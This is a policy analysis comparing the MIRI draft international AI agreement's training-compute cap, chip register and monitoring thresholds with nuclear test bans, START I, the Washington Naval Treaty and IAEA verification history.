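If training methods become six times as efficient each year, they become 36 times as efficient in two years. A run at the Article IV cap of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train today. To hold capability constant, the coalition would have to cut the cap to about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than three times the monitoring threshold. The 1974 treaty would have loosened this quickly if a legal 150-kiloton explosion in 1978 had done as much damage as a 5,400-kiloton explosion in 1976.

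The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three Llama generations separately give improvements of about 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and Ho and colleagues report a full range of 1 (no improvement) to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. The table shows the consequences for Article IV after two years. The last column uses MIRI's assumptions about the speed of 16 H100 chips, the largest group that its agreement would leave unmonitored.

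| Improvement per year | FLOP needed today to match a 10^24 run in two years | Cap in two years that would hold capability constant | Time to reach that lower cap on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 2 times | 4 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6 months |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |
| 20 times | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 2 days |
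| 50 times | 2.5 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^20 | 7 hours |

The last column is the most worrying for the draft. Scher and colleagues consider 16 H100s safe to leave unmonitored partly because so few chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If training methods improve sixfold each year, then two years later those chips could match what the original cap allowed in 20 days of running time. A lower cap would help only if inspectors could also find much smaller groups of chips, which Scher and colleagues expect to become quite difficult below about 100 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already concluded that monitoring would have to expand over time or start out broad. They add that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, so cheaper chips compound the effect of better methods.

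Even a fixed cap would slow AI progress. The leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, and better methods alone would have delivered about 0.3 units of that. Progress under a fixed cap would then continue at slightly more than half speed. Models at the cap would take about three and a half years, instead of two, to gain the 1.05 units that separate GPT-5 from the original GPT-4. The cap might also slow the search for better methods, since researchers sometimes need large runs to find out what works. This slowdown could be valuable to governments that want time to prepare, but it falls far short of the halt in the MIRI proposal.

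Evidence from late 2026 suggests that methods matter at least as much as these estimates imply. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), which adds that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks a 10^26 threshold could miss capable systems. Anthropic called that number a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law in 2025, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP instead. These thresholds are for regulation,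 not prohibition, but a tenfold cut in under a year gives some idea of how often a cap might need revision.

The pace may also have changed since Ho and colleagues collected their data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied 13 OpenAI models and found that the models' prediction error on a fixed set of the company's own code had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Larger runs as well as better methods could explain this, so it does not mean that methods are now improving seven times faster, but it is a reason to think the sixfold estimate may be out of date.

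The MIRI draft is now a year old. If training methods have become six times more efficient since its publication, a run of 10^24 FLOP today achieves as much as a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP did in late 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They set their cap below both figures, but developers could probably now train equally capable models without exceeding it.

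One problem is that kilotons measure the result of a test, while FLOP measure what goes into a training run. A FLOP cap is more like a limit on the plutonium in each test device, since designers could learn to get a larger explosion from the same amount. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure more like the kiloton, the unit of a bomb's explosive yield. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends that developers compare models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well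 enough. Better methods reduce the loss, so they would bring a developer closer to the limit instead of letting it build more capable models without approaching it. But pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code by trial and error. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit and still make its models considerably more capable.

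### Moving the threshold and restricting research

Scher and colleagues know that a fixed cap would fail, so they would let the coalition change it. Its technical body would test models trained under the cap to learn what a given number of FLOP can now achieve. If delay would be dangerous, the body's director could lower the threshold immediately for up to thirty days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from an executive council on which the United States and China each hold a veto. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper to Miotti's treaty, had already proposed that an international body set and update the level above which AI development is forbidden.

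The 1974 treaty is not a useful precedent for adjusting a cap, because its own limit has never changed. Holding capability constant would require repeated cuts. At threefold improvement a year, the cap would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and at sixfold in about two and a half. Either government could block any permanent cut, and would be tempted to do so if it was about to benefit from a newly possible model. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for an adjustable cap because it lets its members make technical changes more easily than full amendments. Scher and colleagues suggest that their agreement could make the same distinction.

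Even the initial cap would be hard to agree on. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals that prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. MIRI's cap is the lowest, at 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10^25, and separate proposals by Aguirre and Miotti allow 10^27. At a sixfold improvement per year, the thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest caps equals slightly less than four years of progress.

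Article VIII of the draft tries to slow this improvement by restricting research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but argue that if only computation were limited, capabilities would keep growing through better algorithms. Average rates of improvement can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. If the restrictions worked, the cap would rarely need to change.

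Test bans do not restrict research. The 1974 treaty left weapons laboratories free to study whatever they liked, so Scher and colleagues turn to other precedents, such as the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. The law covered only one country and the guidelines were voluntary, so neither shows that rival governments can stop research at private companies and confirm that it has stopped.

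Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that around 5,000 technical staff work at the leading AI companies, few enough for governments to interview many of them and encourage whistleblowers. This approach assumes that people do the research. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes on more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. The draft agreement would let existing models keep running on monitored chips. If those models can find better training methods, inspectors would have to examine what the models are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model. They also wrote that models in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter yet, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

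### Opposite lessons from the 1963 treaty

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground testing legal, and AI authors have drawn opposite lessons from that omission.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty to support a gradual start. They note that the treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, and an AI agreement could likewise begin with whatever the parties can already check. The comparison appears in their notes on Article V, which would bring AI chips into monitored facilities, so the test ban is a precedent here for a rule about chips. In one version, governments would register and monitor sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following thirty, before moving on to smaller ones.

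Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, treats the same omission as a failure. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed sending inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. Inspections also gave the visiting side a chance to spy. Even agreeing on five inspections might not have produced a comprehensive ban, because the negotiators also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they eventually agreed on left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks. Daley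 fears that AI talks could stall similarly, because checks that reassure one side can expose the other's secrets.

The record after 1963 fits Daley's reading better. Testing continued underground, where about three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place, most of them after the treaty. The United States conducted more tests per year on average after 1963 than before. The treaty did greatly reduce radioactive fallout, although France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Its preamble also called for an end to all nuclear tests, but states took another 33 years to sign a treaty banning them, and that treaty is still not in force. The reduction in fallout probably made ending the remaining tests feel less urgent.

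A gradual AI agreement would not have to stall as the 1963 test ban did. Scher and colleagues describe stages only weeks apart, on a schedule that the parties would accept at the outset, whereas the 1963 treaty set no date for its next step. The nuclear history would be more relevant if governments agreed to monitor only the largest data centers and left the rest for future talks. Developers would then have a reason to spread their training across many smaller sites, much as the weapons laboratories had a reason to test underground. Scher and colleagues see a related danger in their own plan, since a gradual start would give states more time to hide chips.

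Daley's story also points to a weakness in the MIRI draft. Each country would have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year, about what the United States asked of the Soviet Union in 1960. But each inspection would need the consensus of the executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this would let either country block every inspection of its own sites, so it could end up accepting fewer than the three Khrushchev offered.

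### The testing moratorium and the 1996 treaty

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is a closer parallel to an AI pause than any of these treaties, but supporters of a pause seem to make little use of it. In the fall of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing, without a treaty or inspections, while they negotiated a permanent ban. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no promise to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume, and exploded a bomb within days. The United States resumed two weeks later. In October the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons.

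Scher and colleagues do not mention the moratorium in their notes on precedents, which is understandable because they want a verified agreement of unlimited duration, and the moratorium was unverified and lasted less than three years. It is a more useful precedent for people who want one company or country to stop first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which a leading AI company halts its work on more capable models and resumes if others do not pause in response. The summary of his argument relies on game theory and on how companies make decisions, and does not cite nuclear history.

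The moratorium could serve as proof that such a plan is possible, because three rivals stopped testing at about the same time without a binding agreement. It would also be a warning, because the Soviet test series in 1961 caught the United States by surprise and was so large that preparations must have begun while the moratorium still held. A paused AI company would need even less preparation to restart, since it would keep its chips and, under Irving's proposal, its researchers, who would move to safety work and products. Rivals would have to trust that it was not preparing to restart, or find a way to check.

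The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 has a similarly small role in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues cite it and several other treaties for language that protects satellites and other national means of verification from interference. They do not borrow its total prohibition. A FLOP limit of zero would outlaw all machine learning, including spam filters and software that analyzes medical scans. A training cap therefore has to be above zero, and the parties would have to keep agreeing on new limits as methods improve.

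## Arsenal ceilings as a model for limits on chips

In Articles V and VI of the MIRI draft, which deal with chips, Scher and colleagues borrow the methods that states used to declare, locate and track their weapons under arms limitation treaties, but they set no ceiling on the number of chips a country may own. The only numerical limit they support by citing START I and the Washington Naval Treaty is their cap on training runs.

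### A register of chips

Article V would give each country 120 days to find every group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, bring it into a facility open to monitoring, and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and each country would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the coalition's technical body. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

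Scher and colleagues cite two main precedents for the register. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty listed their battleships and battlecruisers with the tonnage of each, and promised to notify one another when they replaced a ship. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons and diagrams of the sites.

Both are sound templates, because any limit on a stock needs an agreed starting inventory. START I is the closer of the two. Its parties updated their data every six months and also recorded serial numbers for the missiles that were hardest to track, those carried on trucks and trains. The naval inventory was much simpler because it listed 70 ships in five navies, and battleships could not be hidden for long.

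A chip register would cover millions of objects, many small enough to carry by hand. The number of sites would be easier to manage. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 former weapons factories. Monitoring large data centers would probably be a task of similar size, which is one reason to gather the chips in fewer places.

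Scher and colleagues give a weaker precedent for gathering AI chips together, a START I rule against keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites, where inspectors might have confused the two kinds of rocket. The rule supports a clause asking countries to avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers, but it offers little support for consolidating the chips. START I contains a better precedent, which Scher and colleagues do not mention. The treaty confined truck-mounted missile launchers to base areas of at most five square kilometers, with no more than ten launchers in each, apart from limited absences. A mobile launcher, like a small cluster of chips, can be moved before anyone confirms where it is.

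Scher and colleagues also want to consolidate chips so that other countries could disable them if one party broke the agreement. Cold War negotiators, by contrast, usually preferred nuclear arsenals that could survive an attack, because a government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them first. Data centers create a slightly different temptation. A government that expected an attack on them might hurry to finish a forbidden training run, and with enough chips it could do so within hours.

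Because most AI chips belong to companies, Article V would let owners keep their chips and use them remotely, even if inspectors required the chips to be moved to a larger site. On legal questions, Scher and colleagues draw on the Chemical Weapons Convention instead of the arsenal treaties. The United States applied that convention to its own companies through a 1998 law. They add that the US government could take private chips for public use if it paid compensation.

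### Following new chips from the factory

A register would soon be out of date if new chips could enter the country unrecorded. Article VI would therefore have inspectors follow AI chips from fabrication through packaging, sale and installation. Any factory where inspectors could not do this would have to stop making AI chips.

The arms control precedent is the INF Treaty, which let each side monitor a former missile factory on the other's territory for thirteen years. American inspectors lived beside a plant in Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They stayed outside the factories and checked what came through the gates. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to hold a relevant missile.

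That arrangement shows that a rival can post inspectors at a sensitive factory for years. The procedure transfers poorly to chips, because the inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile, and almost any vehicle can carry chips. The INF inspectors were also looking for a banned type of missile, so finding one would have proved a violation. Chip inspectors would have to account for thousands of legal chips leaving the factory every day. START I is again somewhat closer, because its inspectors at the Votkinsk factory gate also counted new mobile missiles that the treaty allowed.

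Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside and look to the IAEA for a fuller model. The agency monitors many kinds of nuclear equipment and material along a supply chain, and publishes guidelines for designing factories that are easier to inspect. The chip supply chain is easier to monitor in one respect, because it depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, given a few months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories in the world made the main processors in AI chips. China's own supply chain is growing, as Scher and colleagues concede, so the number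 of factories to watch will probably rise.

Article VI also restricts trade. The precedents for this come from nonproliferation and include the NPT, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and CoCom, the Cold War body through which Western countries kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. Parties could usually sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. Selling chipmaking equipment, even to another party, would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a factory can keep producing chips for many years, while a chip lasts only a few.

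### No national total

The two articles don't require the United States and China to own equal numbers of chips or limit how many either may own. Either could have ten times as many as the other. This is the biggest departure from START I and New START, whose data exchanges and inspections existed to confirm that each side had stayed below a set limit.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents determines which groups of chips need monitoring, but it does not put a ceiling on a country's total. A country could own a data center with a million chips if it accepted inspectors. It could also own any number of separate groups within the limit without inspectors, provided that it did not link the groups, rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring, or break up a larger cluster to escape the rule.

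Paragraph 7 of Article VI comes closer to a ceiling. It would let the executive council limit how many AI chips are produced each year, while allowing enough for replacement and modest growth. This is meant to prevent breakout by a country with a large surplus of chips. A production limit also eventually caps the stock. If chips last five years and the world may produce two million a year, the world's stock will settle at around ten million. But the limit would not determine how countries divide that total.

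Scher and colleagues cite no precedent for this paragraph, but the Washington Naval Treaty offers one. The treaty gave each navy a replacement schedule, under which a new battleship could generally replace an old one only after twenty years. The same rule controlled both construction and total size. A chip treaty could similarly require a country to surrender old chips before installing new ones of equal capacity.

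The draft deals with breakout mainly through its withdrawal clause. A departing country would give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over its monitored clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the withdrawal provisions they could readily find in earlier treaties. It also goes beyond the arsenal ceilings. When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, it was free to start building the missiles the treaty had banned.

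### What START I counted

Scher and colleagues write in their notes on Article IV that START I limited the American and Soviet nuclear stockpiles and made each side phase out more than four thousand warheads.

The treaty's limit of 6,000 covered only the warheads that Article II "attributed to" deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each type of missile counted as carrying an agreed number of warheads, whatever an individual missile had on board. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, no matter how many bombs it could hold. Most American bombers with such missiles counted as ten warheads, though some could carry twenty. Warheads in storage did not count.

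Under these counting rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271, so Scher and colleagues are right that each side had to cut more than four thousand. But these totals include only the warheads counted under the treaty. The full American stockpile at the time was about 21,000 and the Soviet one was well over 30,000, and START I did not require either government to dismantle any warheads. It mostly required them to destroy launchers, such as missile silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers. A footnote in the draft describes the treaty more accurately as a limit on deploying warheads, although the footnote omits the missiles on submarines.

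START I did not limit stored warheads, and the United States took advantage of this for years by keeping thousands that it could have put back on missiles. Anyone who used the treaty as a template for a chip ceiling would have to decide whether to exempt stored chips too. Article V covers chips in storage, as New START covered launchers in storage.

The H100-equivalent works much like START I's attribution rules. It rates each chip by its published speed, as START I assigned each missile type a number of warheads. This makes counting simple but gives an advantage to designs that the rule undercounts. START I deliberately favored bombers this way because they are slow and less suited to a surprise attack. A chip rule based on speed alone would favor chips with unusually large memories, even if no one intended it. The draft therefore sets a separate memory limit for unmonitored clusters, equal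 to the memory of 16 H100s.

### A cut or a freeze

START I is a doubtful precedent for the training cap, even when its numbers are described correctly. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up weapons they already had. Article IV would leave existing models in place and forbid only new ones above the cap, which is closer to a freeze on construction than to a cut.

The Washington Naval Treaty both cut existing fleets and limited new ships. Scher and colleagues cite the cuts, which sent dozens of capital ships to the scrapyard. The 35,000-ton limit on new battleships is a better match for Article IV. Britain kept HMS *Hood*, which the treaty listed at 41,200 tons, but nobody could build another ship as large. The treaty also halted almost all battleship construction for about ten years. The naval powers therefore accepted a limit on new ships below the size of one already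 afloat, and AI developers would have to accept the same kind of limit under the draft.

Exempting existing AI models concedes much more than exempting *Hood* did. The ship aged and the Royal Navy could not duplicate it, but developers can copy a model at almost no cost and run it on every chip they own.

The cuts would be a natural precedent for reducing the number of chips. Scher made a similar comparison in the 2025 talk, between decommissioning a data center and decommissioning nuclear weapons under START. The draft does not require such a reduction. Inspectors could order chips switched off if they could not verify how the owner was using them, but the chips would remain.

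### How chips turn into training runs

A country with 1,550 warheads still has 1,550 a year later, but a fixed number of chips can do more computation the longer they run.

Scher and colleagues assume training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit speed. They also assume that developers achieve 50 percent of that speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second and reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins under Article IV, in about 7.3 days. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters and to a run of 10^26 FLOP.

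| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

The bottom rows are unrealistic, since nobody could organize a million chips for a ten-second run, but they still show that a chip ceiling cannot replace a training cap at MIRI's level. To stop a country from completing a run of 10^24 FLOP within a year, a ceiling would have to allow it no more than 32 H100-equivalents, which would end nearly all commercial use of AI. A ceiling high enough to keep existing services running would allow many forbidden runs a day, so inspectors would still have to check what the chips were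 doing.

A ceiling could do more against much larger training runs. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, a country that broke its promises would need about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP, perhaps long enough for others to notice and respond. With a million, it would need little more than a day. But a limit of 10,000 per country would mean switching off most of the AI chips now in use. START I, by comparison, cut the two sides' counted warheads by around 40 percent over seven years.

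Limiting chips also restricts how many copies of a model can run at once, which a training cap does not. A country with twice the chips can run roughly twice as many copies, including copies doing AI research. In this respect a chip ceiling resembles an arsenal ceiling, since both limit how much of an existing capability a state can use at one time.

### Is 16 chips too few?

An early reader of the MIRI proposal objected that its limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters was needlessly strict. The largest training runs have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the slower 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take almost 2,000 years to match one. Even if training methods became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would take about 50 years, so the reader suggested a limit of 64.

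Most of the disagreement is about training runs. Scher and colleagues want to prevent runs 1/500 the size of the one in the objection, and 64 chips using 8-bit numbers could complete such a run in six months. People who find today's largest models tolerable will think a limit of 16 chips is far too low, while those who want to cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP will think a limit of 64 is too high.

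The objection also assumes little progress in training methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, they become ten times as efficient in about two years. At a sixfold yearly improvement, that takes about fifteen months. A limit of 64 would stay safe for decades only if the restrictions on research worked very well.

Another reason Scher and colleagues give for choosing 16 is that the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that much hardware. This reason will weaken as chips get cheaper. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, the same capacity will cost about $36,000 after ten years, although the draft's restrictions on chip design might slow the fall in price.

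A higher chip limit would be easier to verify. Scher and colleagues expect data centers with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect their 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce. The negotiators of SALT I limited missile launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines. They did not limit warheads, partly because satellites could not see inside a missile. The limit was easy to check, but both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. Scher and colleagues instead based their limit on what they think is dangerous, and accepted that it would be harder to verify.

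The limit is provisional. In an August 2025 talk, Scher put it at eight H100-equivalents, and the draft says it might have to return to eight.

The number of chips in a cluster matters less if developers can train a model across many small clusters connected by the internet. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run of this kind was only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. That is reassuring for anyone worried about secret copies of the most advanced systems, but less so under the MIRI draft, because 0.1 percent of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is half of the Article IV cap and 50 times the level at which monitoring begins.

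### Plans that come closer to a ceiling

Few if any published proposals limit each country to a fixed number of chips, as New START limited each side to a fixed number of warheads. The closest candidate is Plan A, the program in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040.

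Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find about 98.5 percent of the existing ones, and move them to data centers that both could audit. Companies would keep training models there, below a ceiling on capabilities that both countries would raise together and by the same amount. Like an arsenal ceiling, this limit would be equal for both countries, but it would apply to what the models can do and is meant to rise.

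Later in the scenario, nations would limit growth in computing capacity to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview about the plan. Under cap and trade, governments fix a total, divide it into permits and let the holders trade them. The idea comes from pollution control, where the United States has used it since the 1990s to reduce sulfur dioxide from power plants. It fits poorly with the arsenal treaties, because none of them let one side buy the other's unused allowance of warheads. The total would also rise, unlike New START's, so it would limit the pace of growth but not the eventual size.

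Plan A's supporters cite START I and New START as a warning that deals lapse. Astral Codex Ten points to New START's suspension and expiry, and concludes that the United States and China should get what they want from an AI deal within a decade or two. But each treaty was in force for 15 years, and a deal running from 2029 to 2040 would need only 11. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is the better warning, because the United States abandoned it after about two years of implementation.

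Plan A and the MIRI draft also differ in how many missing chips they could tolerate. A country that owned five million H100-equivalents and hid 1.5 percent of them would have 75,000 secret chips, enough to reach MIRI's cap in under four hours and 10^26 FLOP in 16 days. That would defeat the MIRI agreement. Plan A could tolerate this many hidden chips because legal AI development would continue in the open, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to produce a runaway improvement in AI.

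The larger danger comes from the chips that everyone knows about. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* defends letting computing power grow while the two countries cooperate, provided that they prepare for a breakdown. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapses after years of chip production, the race that follows will be much faster than if there had never been a deal. A faster race makes little difference to someone who already puts the chance of extinction without a deal at 99 percent. But if someone puts it at 10 percent, because a shortage of chips would otherwise slow AI down, the deal could make things much worse.

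The AI Futures Project's answer to breakout is "mutually assured compute destruction," an arrangement in which either government could destroy the other's computing capacity if it was willing to lose its own. Arms controllers have usually limited the reserve instead. START I, for example, allowed each side only 250 spare missiles for its mobile launchers. A ceiling on chips, or the production limit in Article VI, would follow that example, but it would also prevent much of the economic growth that is supposed to make Plan A attractive.

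*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan as only half an agreement because it gives plenty of detail about making computing visible and about the threat of destruction, but no procedures for making decisions. A fixed ceiling needs fewer such procedures because the parties settle the number before they sign. If the ceiling rises every year, the parties have to renegotiate every year, and the arsenal treaties offer little guidance on how to do that.

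Other proposals from the same group limit how companies use their chips rather than how many they have. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that American companies might have to devote at least 70 percent of their computing to customers and 25 percent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider a 15 percent cap on the share of computing that a company uses to make models more capable. In their illustration, a company uses 64 percent for this before the cap. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay a runaway improvement in AI by a year, and they say governments should use that year to set up Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

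A percentage cap is a weak substitute for a fixed ceiling when the total keeps growing. Under a 15 percent cap, a company with a million H100-equivalents could use 150,000 of them, and a training run on all 150,000 would reach 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. If the company doubled its chips, the same run would take about four days. To hold the permitted number of chips steady, regulators would have to halve the percentage each time the company doubled its stock.

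Limits on use also depend on knowing what chips exist. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies could evade nearly any restriction on AI research by doing it on computers that nobody effectively monitors. He wants companies to report regularly how they use their computing power and outside auditors to check the reports. Those auditors would need something like the register in Article V, so START I's data exchange is a useful model even for a plan that doesn't limit how many chips companies buy.

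## What the nuclear verification record is taken to show

A register of chips deters cheating only if inspectors can detect false entries. Baker's 2023 study is the fullest attempt to judge from nuclear history whether they could. Baker, then at Stanford, did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. The study covers only how to check compliance, not whether an AI treaty is desirable or whether governments could agree on its rules.

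Baker compares nuclear nonproliferation treaties, arms limitation treaties between Washington and Moscow, and test bans. For each kind of agreement, Baker examines the strongest verification system that states have widely used and finds no publicly known serious violation that it missed.

| Kind of agreement | Strongest system | What it caught | What it has not faced, as far as anyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
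| Nonproliferation | IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access | Undeclared nuclear work in Iran | A state building a secret fuel plant while the protocol applies |
| Arms limitation | Data exchanges, inspections and satellites under INF, START I and New START | One banned Russian missile | A secret arsenal far above a ceiling |
| Test bans | The International Monitoring System, a network of about 300 sensor stations | All six North Korean tests | A hidden test, unless the recent American accusation against China is true |

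### The compliance record

The nonproliferation record looks strong partly because Baker judges it by its best system. Ordinary IAEA safeguards work well at sites that states declare. Inspectors aim for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting it if a state removes enough of the most sensitive material for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. In about fifty years, no state seems to have taken that much from a declared site.

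States that wanted a bomb worked outside the inspected sites, and ordinary safeguards missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Some of Iraq's secret work went on in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and the International Atomic Energy Agency learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the 1991 Gulf War. The negotiators who designed these safeguards seem to have assumed that few countries could build a complete nuclear fuel industry in secret, and that intelligence agencies would spot any that tried. They also thought governments would never let inspectors go wherever they liked.

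The discovery in Iraq led governments to create the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places, usually at a day's notice. The protocol has no known failures, but it has seldom been tested. By Baker's count, Iran is the only country to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying it, and Iran denies having done so. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at three undeclared Iranian sites. The IAEA has since linked most of this material to a program that ran until the early 2000s, so inspectors found the evidence many years late.

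Inspectors also rarely find secret sites on their own. Baker looks at the four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency acted mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the war. An AI inspectorate would probably also depend on intelligence agencies to find hidden data centers, and would have fewer physical clues. Uranium centrifuges shed particles that an inspector can pick up with a cloth, and Baker knows of no equivalent for AI chips.

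The arms limitation treaties INF, START I and New START have led to one allegation of serious secret cheating. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Baker estimates that Russia had begun developing the missile about five years earlier. Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher and at shorter range from a mobile one, so neither set of tests looked illegal by itself. By 2019 Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet intermediate-range force before the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate because it gave warning before Russia gained a substantial advantage.

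This case provides little evidence about inspections, however. According to Menzel, the INF Treaty provided for short-notice inspections and factory monitoring for only thirteen years, until 2001, so only satellites and other intelligence sources were available to detect the Russian missile. A five-year delay would also be far too long for an AI agreement, since a training run takes months and its developer can copy the finished model immediately.

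Baker acknowledges a larger gap in the evidence. Nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught an arsenal kept far above the agreed limits, because few people believe that either side tried to keep one. Fear of detection may have deterred both sides, but they may also have had little wish to cheat. Baker cites the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which had no verification system of its own. American intelligence agencies doubted that they could verify Russian compliance once START I expired, but expected Russia to comply anyway because a larger arsenal was expensive to maintain. An AI agreement could not count on expense to discourage cheating, because companies and governments are spending heavily to get more chips.

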